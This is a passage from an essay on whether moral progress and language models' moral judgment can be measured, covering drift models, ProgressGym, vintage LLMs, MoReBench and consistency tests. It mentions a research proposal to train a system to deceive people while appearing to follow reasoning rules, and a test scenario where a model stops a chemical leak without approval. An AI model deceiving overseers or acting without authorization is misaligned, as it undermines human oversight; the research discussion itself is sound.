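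A side may also win a moral dispute only because it has become more powerful. The growth of manufacturing in Britain gave influence to people who had little money at stake in slavery. That may explain why abolitionists won when they did, but it doesn't explain why Newton condemned his own past. A historian would need to compare abolition in many countries to separate the effect of power from that of changing moral views, but Anderson's argument draws mainly on a few.

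In *The Ethical Project* (2011), Philip Kitcher treats ethics as a tool that people developed to deal with failures of cooperation and concern for others. Progress means solving such problems better, much as doctors can improve a treatment without a theory of perfect health. This lets Kitcher avoid the question of whether history is approaching a moral truth, and it makes progress easier to observe. But as with Dewey's way of judging solutions, people must first agree on what the problem is.

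### Who reads the verdict, and when

The philosopher Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Does the Arc of History Bend Toward Justice?*, raises the main objection, which is that people who hold their own society's values will naturally judge earlier societies to be worse, whatever those values are.

A small calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a society's view on some issue is a number, and in each generation it moves up or down by 0.1 at random. After *n* generations, its typical distance from the starting point is

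0.1 × √*n*.

Someone who grades the past by today's view will find that people were typically 0.4 away from it 16 generations ago, 0.2 away 4 generations ago and 0.1 away 1 generation ago. On average, history will seem to have been closing in on the present view, and people in every earlier generation would have had the same impression about their own view.

Schwitzgebel suggests that if values drift at random, trends should be temporary, and societies should leave any position as easily as they reached it. But if there is a moral truth that societies tend to discover, they should move towards it and stay near it. Testing this would require records of moral views from many cultures over centuries, which some researchers have started to extract from old texts. *Text-based inference of moral sentiment change* (Xie, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues, 2020) traces attitudes to slavery and democracy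 using the words that appear near one another in historical writing.

The test could rule out random drift. Huemer's evidence already counts against drift, though he chose his issues knowing how they had turned out. But a steady trend shows only that something is moving opinion in one direction, and that could be safety or economic change rather than truth.

Moral trends also reverse. As Huemer mentions, people in ancient Greece were more likely to accept homosexuality. A Londoner in 1785 who trusted the verdict of history would have concluded that later generations had corrected the Greeks' error, and would have seen Bentham's essay as a return to that error. France abolished slavery in 1794, restored it in its colonies in 1802 and abolished it again in 1848. Researchers on breast screening could wait for the next screening round, but nobody knows how long the follow-up on a moral question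 should be.

### Predicting which opinions will gain ground

In 2019 Pontus Strimling and colleagues published a theory of why some moral opinions spread. They divided arguments into kinds, such as harm and fairness or authority and purity, and measured how strongly each kind supported each side of an issue. They predicted that the side with the better harm and fairness arguments would gain support among both liberals and conservatives, and that the greater its advantage, the faster it would gain. The predictions fitted 44 years of American polling well. The study covered 74 issues, according to Stockholm University's *New scientific model can predict moral and political development*. The theory can explain why support for gay rights grew so quickly, since the arguments for same-sex marriage are about fairness and those against it are about authority and purity. Opinion on euthanasia has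 moved more slowly because both sides have strong arguments.

An invented example shows how such a trend can arise. Let *p* be the share of people who support a change. Each year a fraction *a* of the opponents are persuaded to support it and a fraction *b* of the supporters go the other way, so next year's share is

*p* + *a*(1 − *p*) − *bp*.

If *a* is 3% and *b* is 1%, support that starts at 25% will reach 53% after 20 years and eventually settle at 75%. The calculation is the same whether or not the change is a good one.

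Later studies support parts of the theory. In *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, Jansson and Strimling (2025) gave 375 people arguments about nine issues. According to the Institute for Futures Studies' summary, *Built-in moral tilt in the public debate*, arguments about care and fairness could sway both liberals and conservatives, while the more conservative kinds of argument mostly persuaded people who were already conservative. The evidence on discussion is mixed. In two large American surveys, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2022) found that more frequent political discussion was associated with more liberal opinions among liberals, but they found little such association among conservatives.

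These studies come from one group of researchers and their collaborators, so a test by others would be valuable. The 2019 study also used polling from years that had already passed. Not every later trend has fitted the findings. In Gallup's polls, support for same-sex marriage among Republicans fell from 55% in 2022 to 41% in 2025.

If the theory is broadly right, it gives Huemer's opponents the common cause they need. Liberal opinions could spread on many issues because the arguments for them persuade more kinds of people. Huemer could answer that arguments about harm and fairness persuade nearly everyone because harm and fairness are what matter. He may be right, but the polls would look the same if people merely happened to share those concerns.

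### Language models that learn from old texts

Some AI researchers have used later values as a standard for grading models. In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) worried that AI systems would reinforce today's moral mistakes, and wanted models that could anticipate moral progress. They took two versions of Meta's Llama 3 and trained them further on texts from each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first. They then measured each model's values on 19 scales using 5,104 questions.

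In the PG-Predict test, a program learns from models of successive centuries and scores higher the closer its values are to those of later centuries. The score is a sum that includes, for each century, the program's highest similarity to that century or any later one. Suppose a program's similarity to three successive centuries is 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The highest is always the last, so it scores 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.8 = 2.4. A program with the same similarities in reverse order scores 0.8 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 1.5.

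Qiu and colleagues call this a measure of progress, but the scoring assumes that later values are better. The later models, which they call "ground truth", are only a reference standard, since they reflect what people later wrote.

The models may not represent earlier centuries well either, because Llama 3 had already learned from modern text. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) found that people could still tell a modern model's imitations of period prose from the real thing, even after further training on period text. They tentatively concluded that researchers may have to train models on old texts from the start. Imitation has since improved. In *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, the modern model Kimi K3 missed the intended date by 6.6 years, compared with 12.6 for a model trained only on old texts. But a model that sounds like 1900 may still be using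 information from later periods.

Several groups have now trained models on old texts alone. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on English texts from before 1913. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a model of classical Chinese with a cutoff of 1840. That model reproduces its sources' views on gender, ethnicity and social rank. The largest of these projects may be Talkie, which was trained on 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of English published before 1931. Talkie predicts that a second world war is unlikely, according to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*.

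Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), in *Time Machine Experiments*, had Talkie and the modern model GPT-5.5 complete sentences about twelve moral questions, including interracial marriage, contraception and paid work for married women. The models gave opposite answers to ten. The researchers had chosen contested questions, and they had to force GPT-5.5 to pick a side because it often did not. Each model scores 2 out of 12 when the other's answers are the standard, so the comparison is evidence of progress only to someone who has already decided which answers are right.

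The experiment also suggests how people judge the morals of the past. Its 240 participants each talked with one of the two models and tried to predict its answers. Beforehand, they thought people a century ago had valued being "kind, honest, nice, and good" more than people do today. Among those who talked with Talkie, the rating of people a century ago fell from 5.49 to 4.66 on a seven-point scale, while in the other group it fell only from 5.54 to 5.39. The participants had seen a model's opinions on disputed questions but had learned little about how honest people were in the 1920s. Some may have lowered their ratings because those opinions differed from their own, though approval of hitting children, for example, is also some evidence about how kind people were.

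### What a fair test would need

A fair test of moral foresight must include forgotten dissenters. Lay is famous partly because his side won. Suppose 1,000 eccentrics each reject common opinion on ten issues at random, and later generations come to reject it on one issue in ten. By luck alone, about 13 of the 1,000 would be ahead of their time on at least four issues. Researchers should therefore choose disputes from the records of a given year without looking at how they ended, and count all of each person's judgments. Bentham's record would then include his defense of torture in some circumstances and his plan to confine paupers in workhouses run for profit.

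Anyone testing a language model this way would also need to make sure that nothing from after the cutoff had reached it. Yakura and colleagues add that researchers should report which texts the model learned from, how they chose its questions and answers, and how it differs from any model they compare it with. The texts are a particular problem because the people with the most reason to object to a practice often published the least. In *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, a historian explored the characters Talkie produced and found mostly well-off, literate people such as physicians, journalists and gentlemen.

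The model should also have to beat a simple rule. Strimling's results suggest that anyone can predict many changes in opinion by choosing the side with the better arguments about harm and fairness, so a model that did no better would have shown no special insight.

Even a model that passed would have shown only that it could forecast opinion. People can forecast a moral change that they think is a mistake. In 1907, an opponent of eugenics could have correctly predicted that more states would pass sterilization laws. A supporter who predicted the same thing would have had an equally good record.

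People also don't accept later opinion as a test before they know the result. If a reliable forecaster announced that nearly everyone would approve of slavery again in 2300, few people today would conclude that slavery is right. Most would ask what had gone wrong, and whether conquest or propaganda had changed people's minds. By contrast, a chess player who learns that a tablebase contradicts her judgment of a position has to accept that she was wrong.

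A defender of the delayed verdict can reply that we should take a change in moral opinion more seriously if it came about through free and informed discussion among everyone affected. That is reasonable, but it makes the verdict's weight depend on the quality of the discussion rather than on when it takes place. People could hold such a discussion now, and they would still be making the moral judgments that McGrath wanted an independent way to check.

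## How language models' moral judgments are scored without an outcome

Researchers testing a language model's moral judgment today don't have a later generation's opinion to score it against. They have instead asked people which answers they prefer, compared models' answers with those of annotators or philosophers, and checked whether the answers are consistent. Each method treats some standard as the truth, and that standard determines whether researchers could recognize a model with better judgment than people.

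### Asking people which explanation is better

Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, asked 68 undergraduates to explain why ten acts were or were not wrong. Some acts harmed someone, such as robbing a man at gunpoint, and others only broke a convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. Trained raters picked the best student answer for each act, and the researchers paired it with GPT-4's first answer. They showed the pairs to 286 American adults without mentioning that a computer had written one answer in each pair.

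For each of ten qualities, participants could choose one of the two answers or neither. They preferred GPT-4's answers on seven qualities, including virtue, fairness and trustworthiness, and had no clear preference on the other three, including compassion. The margins were modest. When asked which answer in each of the ten pairs they agreed with more, participants chose GPT-4's about two more times, on average, than they chose the students'.

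This experiment used participants' approval as the measure of a correct answer. Both answers in the robbery pair say that the act is wrong, so participants could prefer one only for its explanation or wording. GPT-4's answers were also longer, averaging 405 characters compared with 324. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the preference to style.

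*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared models with the public and with an expert. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, people rated a GPT model's explanations slightly above those of other participants. In a second study, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas from "The Ethicist", a New York Times column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. They rated GPT-4o's advice as more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's, with no significant difference in nuance. When the paper was a preprint, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Scientific American that people should be skeptical of such results.

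A rating for moral correctness records what the participants believed rather than how accurate the advice was. If most of them were wrong about a dilemma, an adviser who got it right could be rated lower for it.

Approval can sometimes reward a better judge, though. People often recognize a good reason they would not have thought of themselves, and a participant who at first disagreed with an answer could change her mind while reading it. But a clever bad argument could also change her mind, and the ratings would look the same in both cases. Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* relies on the same kind of evidence when it invites readers to see how capable models have become by asking one about a moral problem from their own lives.

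Approval also depends on who people think is giving the advice. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, showed people advice from Appiah and GPT-4 on the same dilemmas. Participants who knew the sources preferred Appiah's advice 53.2% of the time, and those who did not know preferred it 46.3% of the time. Both groups read the same advice, so its quality cannot explain the 6.9-point difference.

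### Whether raters can recognize expertise

Lay raters may miss mistakes that an expert would notice, so a 2023 pilot study by Meincke and colleagues also recruited academics and clergy. The study used dilemmas published after GPT-4's release and gave the model a sample of Appiah's writing to imitate, which makes memory and style less likely explanations for its success. Participants overall chose GPT-4's advice 57% of the time. The experts chose it 55.5% of the time, but only 11 of them made direct choices, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about one-third to three-quarters. Participants were also choosing the more useful advice, which may not always be the right advice.

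Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, entered philosophers in the competition. They asked people and six language models to identify what mattered morally in a scenario, weigh it, give reasons, reach a conclusion and say what else they needed to know. Lay raters then compared pairs of answers on each of these five skills. From their choices, the researchers calculated a strength β for each competitor, with laypeople at 0. The chance that a rater prefers competitor *i* to competitor *j* is

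1 / (1 + e^−(β*ᵢ* − β*ⱼ*)).

On 12 scenarios from earlier studies, every model did at least as well as the laypeople on all five skills. GPT-4o scored 0.33 for identifying what mattered, which means raters would prefer its answer to a layperson's about 58% of the time.

The second experiment used 12 new scenarios, which mixed relevant details with irrelevant ones and avoided morally loaded words. Three of the models now did worse than laypeople at identifying what mattered. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored −0.35, which corresponds to winning about 41% of comparisons with a layperson. Kilov and colleagues conclude that ready-made scenarios make models look better than they are, because the writer has already picked out the relevant details. This is plausible, but the models might also have done better on the older scenarios because they had seen them during training, and the experiment does not separate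 the two explanations.

The philosophers did no better than laypeople on any of the five skills. Perhaps philosophers reason no better than other people about everyday dilemmas. The researchers had also picked the best of several lay answers to each scenario, so the philosophers faced unusually strong competition. But the 586 lay raters may have been unable to recognize better reasoning, as Cholbi's credentials problem would suggest. If so, they could also have missed expertise in a model.

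The raters also often disagreed with one another. On average, about 73% of those who judged the same pair chose the more popular answer. Groups of eight or nine people choosing by coin toss would average about 64%.

### Inferring the answer from disagreement

Disagreement among people gives some evidence of who is reliable. In *Beyond Human Judgment*, Skorski and Landowska (2025) used this evidence to score language models on more than 100,000 tweets, news passages and Reddit comments that nearly 700 people had annotated. The models had to mark which of five moral values each text expressed: care, fairness, loyalty, authority or sanctity. A post that calls marriage sacred, for example, expresses sanctity. An annotator can mark this correctly without agreeing with the post, so a high score shows that a model can recognize moral language but doesn't show that it can tell right from wrong.

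Skorski and Landowska did not take a majority vote as the truth. For each text, they calculated how likely each possible answer *k* was to be correct:

P(*k*) ∝ π*ₖ* × θ₁(*k*, *y*₁) × θ₂(*k*, *y*₂) × …

Here π*ₖ* is how often *k* is the correct answer, and θ₁(*k*, *y*₁) is how often the first annotator gives the answer *y*₁ when *k* is correct. A computer estimates the annotators' reliability and the correct answers together.

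On average, the annotators missed 52.7% of the moral values that were present by this method and saw 10.1% of those that were not. Suppose that 30% of texts express care, and that one of three average annotators marks a particular text for care while the other two do not. The two possibilities have weights of

0.3 × 0.473 × 0.527² = 0.039 for care, and
0.7 × 0.101 × 0.899² = 0.057 for no care.

The chance that the text expresses care is 0.039 / 0.096, or 41%, although under a majority vote the answer would have been no. If the one annotator who marked it were known to be unusually reliable, the method could favor her label over the other two. A model that is better than most annotators can therefore rank above them.

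By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick typically ranked in the top quarter of annotators. They missed only 19.4% of the values but raised more false alarms, at 16.1%. However, two of them ranked at the 14th percentile for detecting whether a Reddit comment had any moral content. That probably means last place, since only six people had annotated those comments.

The method favors the models because Skorski and Landowska added each one as another annotator, so its own answers helped determine what counted as correct. If a model with the average error rates also marks the text in the example for care, the chance that care is the correct answer rises from 41% to 78%. The news passages had only about 1.3 human annotations each, so the model was often one of just two annotators. The three models ranked highest on those passages.

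The calculation also assumes that annotators make mistakes independently. If they all miss the same subtle kind of moral language, the method will tend to treat it as absent and count a model's correct answer as a false alarm. Skorski and Landowska asked an outside expert about some posts in which a model had labeled much more moral content than the annotators had, and the expert agreed with the model's labels in most of them. This supports their conclusion, but it is only one person's opinion, and they chose the posts because the model had labeled more moral content in them.

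### A disputed answer key

Philosophers can also write down in advance what a good answer should contain. *MoReBench* (2025), a benchmark by Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues, has 1,000 moral dilemmas. For each one, experts in moral philosophy wrote a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. A language model then checks whether an answer meets each criterion. Leading models have scored only about 60–75%.

A model gets no credit on this test for a good point that the philosopher did not think of. A model with better judgment than the philosopher could at most get full marks, and only by making every point on the philosopher's list.

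Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* that the low scores are largely due to the rubrics and the way the test asks for answers. Lazar had also worked with Kilov on the earlier experiments. For 100 of the dilemmas, he and Zhu asked models to write a rubric, as the philosophers had, and the judge checked how much of the philosopher's rubric each model's rubric covered.

| Model | Score for answering the dilemma | Share of the philosopher's rubric that the model's rubric covered |
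|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9% | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2% | 88.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.5% | 86.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 54.1% | 85.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 58.4% | 83.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.4% | 81.2% |

The models evidently could list many considerations that they left out of their answers. But adding considerations that don't matter lowers a model's score on this measure only slightly. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, also covered more than the much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, so a higher score is probably not much evidence of better judgment. It is also hard to tell whether 89% is high without knowing how much of one philosopher's rubric another philosopher would cover.

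Zhu and Lazar then compared rubrics from 11 models with the philosophers' on 100 dilemmas chosen to favor the philosophers. They counted 5,748 points that only a model had listed and 2,542 that only a philosopher had, a ratio of 2.26 to 1.

The models raised more points than the philosophers mainly because they said more about how to reason or give advice, such as separating facts from assumptions. The two groups were nearly even on points about consequences and the obligations of particular roles, but the models had more about duties, rights or autonomy, at 397 compared with 237. Across these three categories, 1,448 points came only from models and 1,330 only from philosophers. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that some people would not count general advice about reasoning as a moral consideration.

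Zhu and Lazar also revised the scoring criteria. MoReBench's philosophers had instructions to write criteria that most good answers would meet, not criteria tied to one line of argument. Zhu and Lazar had GPT-5.4 check all 11,450 criteria for the 500 public dilemmas and rewrite any that broke this rule, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the changes. The two models changed 44% of the criteria, and the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9% to 89.3%.

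When OpenAI's engineers suspected that a programming test was faulty, they could run a working program and see the test reject it. Zhu and Lazar could appeal only to rules about how to write criteria. Some of these rules are easy to apply. MoReBench's criteria were each meant to cover one aspect of an answer, and a demand for something "suitable and humane" clearly covers two. But to decide whether most good answers would make a certain point, we need to know which answers are good, which is what the rubric was meant to determine.

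Suppose a nurse discovers that a colleague has been falsifying patients' records. To meet the philosopher's criterion, an answer must consider that the colleague would lose her visa along with her job. The rewritten criterion requires that it consider the consequences for the colleague, so an answer that mentions only the job fails the first criterion and passes the second. The rewrite corrected an unfair criterion if the visa is a minor detail, but it hid a weakness in the model if a good adviser would have noticed the visa.

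The evidence so far does not clearly favor either side. Kilov and colleagues found that several models were poor at noticing important details, and the points that only philosophers listed were more often about careers, reputations and relationships. A more general key could hide this difference. But the models listed 185 points about deception or manipulation that the philosophers had not, while the philosophers listed 23 that the models had not. Most people would agree that deception matters in a moral dilemma, so the original key probably omitted some reasonable points.

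The models' scores are also closer together under the new key. Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scored 89.0%, slightly above Gemini 3.1 Pro at 88.9%. Zhu and Lazar infer that even small models can analyze dilemmas of this kind well. The scores may also be high because the new criteria are too easy to meet. Either way, most models score about 90%, so the test is poorly suited to finding one with exceptional judgment.

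Language models did the rewriting and most of the judging, so they may have favored the kind of answer that language models give. Philosophers could compare the versions of each criterion without knowing which came from a model. That would show which versions they prefer, but not whether they were right to reject any point a model had made.

No person has taken the original test, so Zhu and Lazar concede that nobody can tell whether a human would score above or below 60%. This is a strong reason not to treat the low scores as a failure, but it also means that the higher scores don't show that the models are as good as people. RIET Lab gave a small test of moral reasoning to twelve leading models and attributes much of their low scores to the format and framing of the task.

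### Testing a model's reasons

A model could satisfy raters and rubrics by imitating the way people talk about ethics. Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues call this the "facsimile problem" in a 2026 *Nature* paper. They distinguish moral performance, giving acceptable answers, from moral competence, giving them for appropriate reasons. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar similarly object that most existing tests check whether models match human judgments.

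Haas and colleagues describe two other difficulties. Moral decisions depend on many considerations at once, some of them not moral, and people around the world hold different moral views. The researchers propose a program that includes tests to expose imitation and tests to find positive evidence of competence. The University of Alabama at Birmingham, where one of them works, gives the example of a model that decides how to allocate organs for transplant. The researchers think evidence of competence is likely to be the best sign that such a model will behave reliably in many new cases.

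Researchers could test the organ model by changing one detail at a time. If changing the patient's name changed its decision, nearly everyone would agree that something was wrong. They would be more divided if making the patient 20 years older changed its decision. Some people think age should count because a younger patient has more years to gain, while others consider this unfair discrimination. The test would show whether age affects the model's decision, but researchers would have to make a moral judgment about whether it should. If they wrongly believed that age should not count, they would fail a model that correctly took it into account.

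### Testing consistency instead of agreement

Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, proposed a way to avoid most of these judgments. Like the transitivity test, it looks for structure in a model's choices instead of comparing them with people's. They put nine models in charge of three simulated situations, each with two defensible options. In one, a model monitoring a chemical plant has to decide whether to stop a leak without waiting for approval. They ran each situation thousands of times with different wordings and stakes, and checked four conditions:

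- stability: rewording the situation should not change the choice;
- monotonicity: as the stakes rise, the model's choices may shift in one direction but should not go back and forth;
- decisiveness: the model should usually make the same choice in the same situation;
- Pareto viability: if everyone affected prefers one option and everyone in authority permits it, the model should choose it.

Suppose that a model stops the leak in 10%, 30%, 60%, 50% and 90% of runs at five rising levels of harm. Leaving out a correction for chance, its monotonicity is the change from the first level to the last divided by the total movement:

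0.8 / (0.2 + 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.4) = 0.8.

If *p* is the share of runs at each level in which the model acts, its decisiveness is

1 − 4 × the average of *p*(1 − *p*) = 0.30.

The low figure comes from the middle levels, where the model picks each option about half the time. The overall score is the fourth root of the product of the four measures, so a zero on any of them makes it zero.

No model met all four conditions in all three situations. Average scores ranged from 0.53 to 0.75. Rewording alone changed how often eight of the nine models chose an option by more than 50 percentage points in at least one situation, and the largest change was 99 points. Oh and Demberg (2025) had earlier found a similar weakness on written dilemmas. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, they reported that models' answers could change when the options were labelled "(A)" and "(B)" instead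 of "Case 1" and "Case 2".

These are real faults, and people can see them without knowing the correct moral answers. Libert and colleagues also suggest that such models are not yet the kind of thing that can be aligned with human values at all. But they tested only three situations, which is thin evidence for that claim, and they did not test people, whose moral choices can also change with the wording. The method still requires a few moral judgments, since someone has to decide whether two wordings are morally equivalent and who counts as affected, but nearly everyone would accept most of them.

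The score is meant as a minimum requirement, so it does not show which of two consistent models has better judgment. A program that always acted would score 0, because it would act even when everyone agreed that it should not. But a program that acts unless everyone agrees it should not would score a perfect 1, and so would one that acts only when everyone agrees it should. Something similar happened when a customer asked a financial company's AI agent about its data policies. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which nearly always gave the details, scored 0.81, while Kimi K2.6, which followed the company's instruction to withhold them in 85–90% of runs, scored 0.80.

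## What follows if no moral ground truth can be consulted

Suppose 1,000 moral questions each have a right answer, yes or no. Considered human opinion, or what most informed people think after discussion, is wrong about 100 of them. Model A disagrees with that opinion on exactly those 100 questions. Model B disagrees with it on 100 other questions, all of which people got right. Both models score 90% when graded against human opinion, although Model A is right about all 1,000 questions and Model B about only 800.

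Asking more people would not distinguish between the models, because the mistakes are in people's considered opinions. A vote among the two models and the public would not help either. Whenever one model disagrees with the public, the other agrees with the public, so the public's answer would always win.

Evidence about the models' reasons might show which one judges better. Suppose people check the facts behind all 200 disputed answers and find that 30 of Model B's rest on false claims, such as an error about what a drug does, compared with 2 of Model A's. That would be good evidence that Model B is the less careful judge. It would not settle the other 168 answers, which depend on how the models weigh undisputed facts.

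The 900 answers on which each model agrees with people may also be informative. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) reports that language models can agree closely with the majority of human labelers while giving systematically different moral reasons. For example, two models may both tell a doctor not to lie to a patient, one because the patient would want to know and the other because the patient might sue. Removing the risk of a lawsuit could change the second model's answer. But a model with better judgment than ours might also give unfamiliar reasons, so someone still has to decide which reasons are good.

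People have responded to this problem in at least four ways.

### Better judgment that nobody can recognize

One response is that a model like A may well be possible, but we could not tell that we had it. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, gives a general reason in *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019). Dai compares philosophy to a computer that can keep revising its answer. The computer solves a problem if it eventually stops revising and its last answer is correct, but someone watching never knows whether another revision is coming. Similarly, there may always be another objection in philosophy, whereas a proof can end an argument in mathematics.

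Training a model to imitate good philosophers would not remove the difficulty. Dai divides their work into proposing ideas, evaluating them, and changing how they do both in light of past arguments. A model might learn to evaluate ideas from examples. But there are few examples of good new ideas, and the changes happen in people's heads and aren't recorded in training data. The model could match everything philosophers have concluded so far and later reach conclusions that they never would.

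The main objection is that people can often recognize better work than they can produce. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog points out in *Can AI do philosophy?* that it is easier to see that Derek Parfit was an excellent philosopher than to write like him. He suggests that philosophers could grade AI systems on their reasoning and train them to be slightly better than the philosophers themselves. Those systems would then grade the next ones, and so on.

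The ladder works only if each generation correctly recognizes the next improvement. If each has an independent 90% chance of doing so, the chance that ten in a row succeed is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Bentham's Bulldog also concedes that an ideal Kantian and an ideal utilitarian might reason equally well, in which case grading their reasoning would not favor either. In an experiment by Kilov and colleagues, lay raters preferred philosophers' answers no more often than other people's, which is some evidence that even the first step would be difficult. The experiment did not test whether philosophers can recognize better philosophers.

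A commenter on Dai's essay proposed building many models of philosophical reasoning and trusting them once they kept agreeing with one another and with careful human thinkers. Dai replied that they might all fail on a class of problems nobody had thought to test, as Go engines did with rings of stones.

### Whether the claim means anything without a test

A superhuman chess program beats the best human players, but it is much less clear what a model with superhuman moral judgment would do. If nobody can describe a result that would count for or against the claim that a model has such judgment, a critic may reasonably say that the claim has no definite content.

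The critic's case is stronger if moral questions lack objectively right answers. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that there is a single correct way to extend our existing moral practices to questions such as whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. We may still want an AI to extend them in our way because it is ours. On that view, teaching ethics to an AI would be less like teaching it mathematics and more like raising it in a particular culture. A model that reasoned differently from us would then be foreign to us, but we could not say that it was more accurate.

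*Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) describes a more extreme position, moral error theory. Error theorists think that moral statements are attempts to describe objective moral properties, that no such properties exist, and that all moral statements are therefore false. If they are right, Models A and B cannot differ in accuracy.

Contrary to the critic, many statements have a clear meaning even though nobody can test them. Bentham's Bulldog's example is the claim that stars continue to exist after they move beyond the part of the universe we can see. Similarly, in chess, Kling and Horwitz were wrong in 1851 about the endgame of two bishops against a knight, although nobody could prove it until 1983. A player who disagreed with them in 1900 would have made a meaningful and correct claim.

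The critic can answer that the rules of chess already determined the result in 1851. Commenters on Dai's *The Long (Self-)Correction* (2026) argued about whether moral values are already determined in a similar way. One compared finding one's true values to finding the prime factors of a huge number, where someone can search for a century with the best method they know and still miss a factor. Another replied that a number's factors don't depend on the method used to find them, but a person's values may be whatever results from a process of reflection they endorse, with no further fact to miss.

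If values do depend on reflection, the claim that a model has better moral judgment could still mean that it is better than we are at predicting what we would think after learning more and reflecting longer. But the same commenters point out that the result of this reflection may depend on details such as the order in which someone reads books. Carlsmith likewise expects different people to reflect in different ways, so the model's developers would have to choose whose reflection it should predict. The critic is right to demand that anyone who claims superhuman moral judgment say what would make the claim true, but the lack of a test is not evidence that all moral judgments are equally good.

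### Trust carried over from work that people can check

When people cannot check someone's judgment on one question, they often trust it if it has been right on questions they could check. An editor may trust a journalist's account of a private meeting because she has reported public meetings accurately. If moral reasoning uses the same skills as other reasoning, a model might earn trust on moral questions by reasoning well about questions that can be checked.

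Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, distinguishes checking a piece of work from checking the process that produced it. Checking the work is easiest when there is a number to improve, and is still fairly reliable in the experimental sciences. In what he calls conceptual research, which includes philosophy, people can only think about the work and argue, and their disagreements tend to persist, so he suggests relying more on checking the process. Researchers would examine a model's internal workings and its behavior on questions whose answers they can check, to learn whether it will reason equally well on questions whose answers they can't.

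In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the researcher Carl Shulman describes how this might work for moral and philosophical questions:

1. Write down rules of good reasoning, such as asking whether you would accept an argument if it favored the other political side.
2. Have AI systems follow different sets of rules on questions with known answers, and keep the rules that work best. The set should be small, so that nobody can hide the desired answers in it.
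3. Train a system to deceive people while appearing to follow the rules, and improve the rules until it fails.
4. Apply the rules to questions that nobody can check.

Shulman would also test the rules on hard questions whose answers are now known, for example by asking whether a system with only the evidence available in 1900 could have anticipated quantum mechanics. He cites an encouraging precedent from scientific publishing. In some fields only about half of published findings hold up when other researchers repeat the study, but findings hold up much more often when journals agree to publish a study before anyone knows its result. Scientists could find out that this rule works because they could repeat the studies.

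*Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (2026) describes a view that would make this approach more promising. The philosopher Timothy Williamson thinks philosophy is, like mathematics, a science but not a natural science. If he is right, good habits of reasoning from other fields should carry over to philosophy.

But good reasoning may not be enough. Suppose two AI systems make equally accurate forecasts and prove the same theorems, but one thinks the suffering of fish matters and the other does not. No forecast or theorem depends on that difference, so those tests cannot show which system is right about fish. Bentham's Bulldog also worries that a system that starts from mistaken moral intuitions may reason its way to a consistent set of mistaken beliefs. He still personally estimates perhaps a 60% chance that people could in principle build AI that discovers the right answers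 to important moral questions.

One participant in an exchange published by the research group Forethought suggests adding moral cases about which people are already confident to the test. That would rule out a system that approves of torture for fun, but easy cases are a poor test of judgment on hard ones. So a good record in checkable fields is a good reason to trust a model's facts and logic in a moral argument, but a much weaker reason to trust its values.

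### Testing the facts and leaving the values to people

This suggests dividing moral questions into factual claims, which researchers would test with an AI's help, and whatever remains, which is all that people would decide. For example, the algorithm in the bail study could predict who would commit a crime, and the public could decide how many months in jail are as bad as one assault.

The factual part may be larger than people expect. In the same 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman notes that opponents of women's rights relied on false factual claims. Some argued for barring women from a profession because women did not want to enter it, which would have made a ban unnecessary. Defenders of absolute monarchy claimed that God had given kings their authority. When people gave up such claims, many also changed their moral conclusions. Shulman expects better AI to have similar effects on today's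 ideologies. He says we have liked how societies' values changed as their understanding improved, though we judge those changes by the values they produced.

Researchers cannot always separate facts from values. Suppose a country is deciding whether to allow assisted dying, and both sides want to know how often relatives put undue pressure on patients. Researchers can count how many patients talked to their families before asking to die. But if a daughter tells her mother that caring for her is exhausting, someone has to decide whether that is undue pressure or honesty. The study's main result would then contain a moral judgment, even if it looked like a plain number.

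Carlsmith gives the example of manipulation. People would want an AI to give them facts without manipulating them, but to do so it needs a view about which kinds of influence are acceptable. Even a list of true statements can push people towards a conclusion by including some facts and leaving out others.

Dai also doubts that people are good enough at making the remaining choice. *The Long (Self-)Correction* argues that flattery and plausible philosophical arguments easily mislead us, and that we overestimate our own competence. This is a reason to improve how people decide, but it does not show that an AI should decide for them, since nobody has shown that its values are better. Division works best when the two sides already agree about what to count. It can then settle part of the dispute and clarify what they still disagree about.

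### What a reward of human approval teaches

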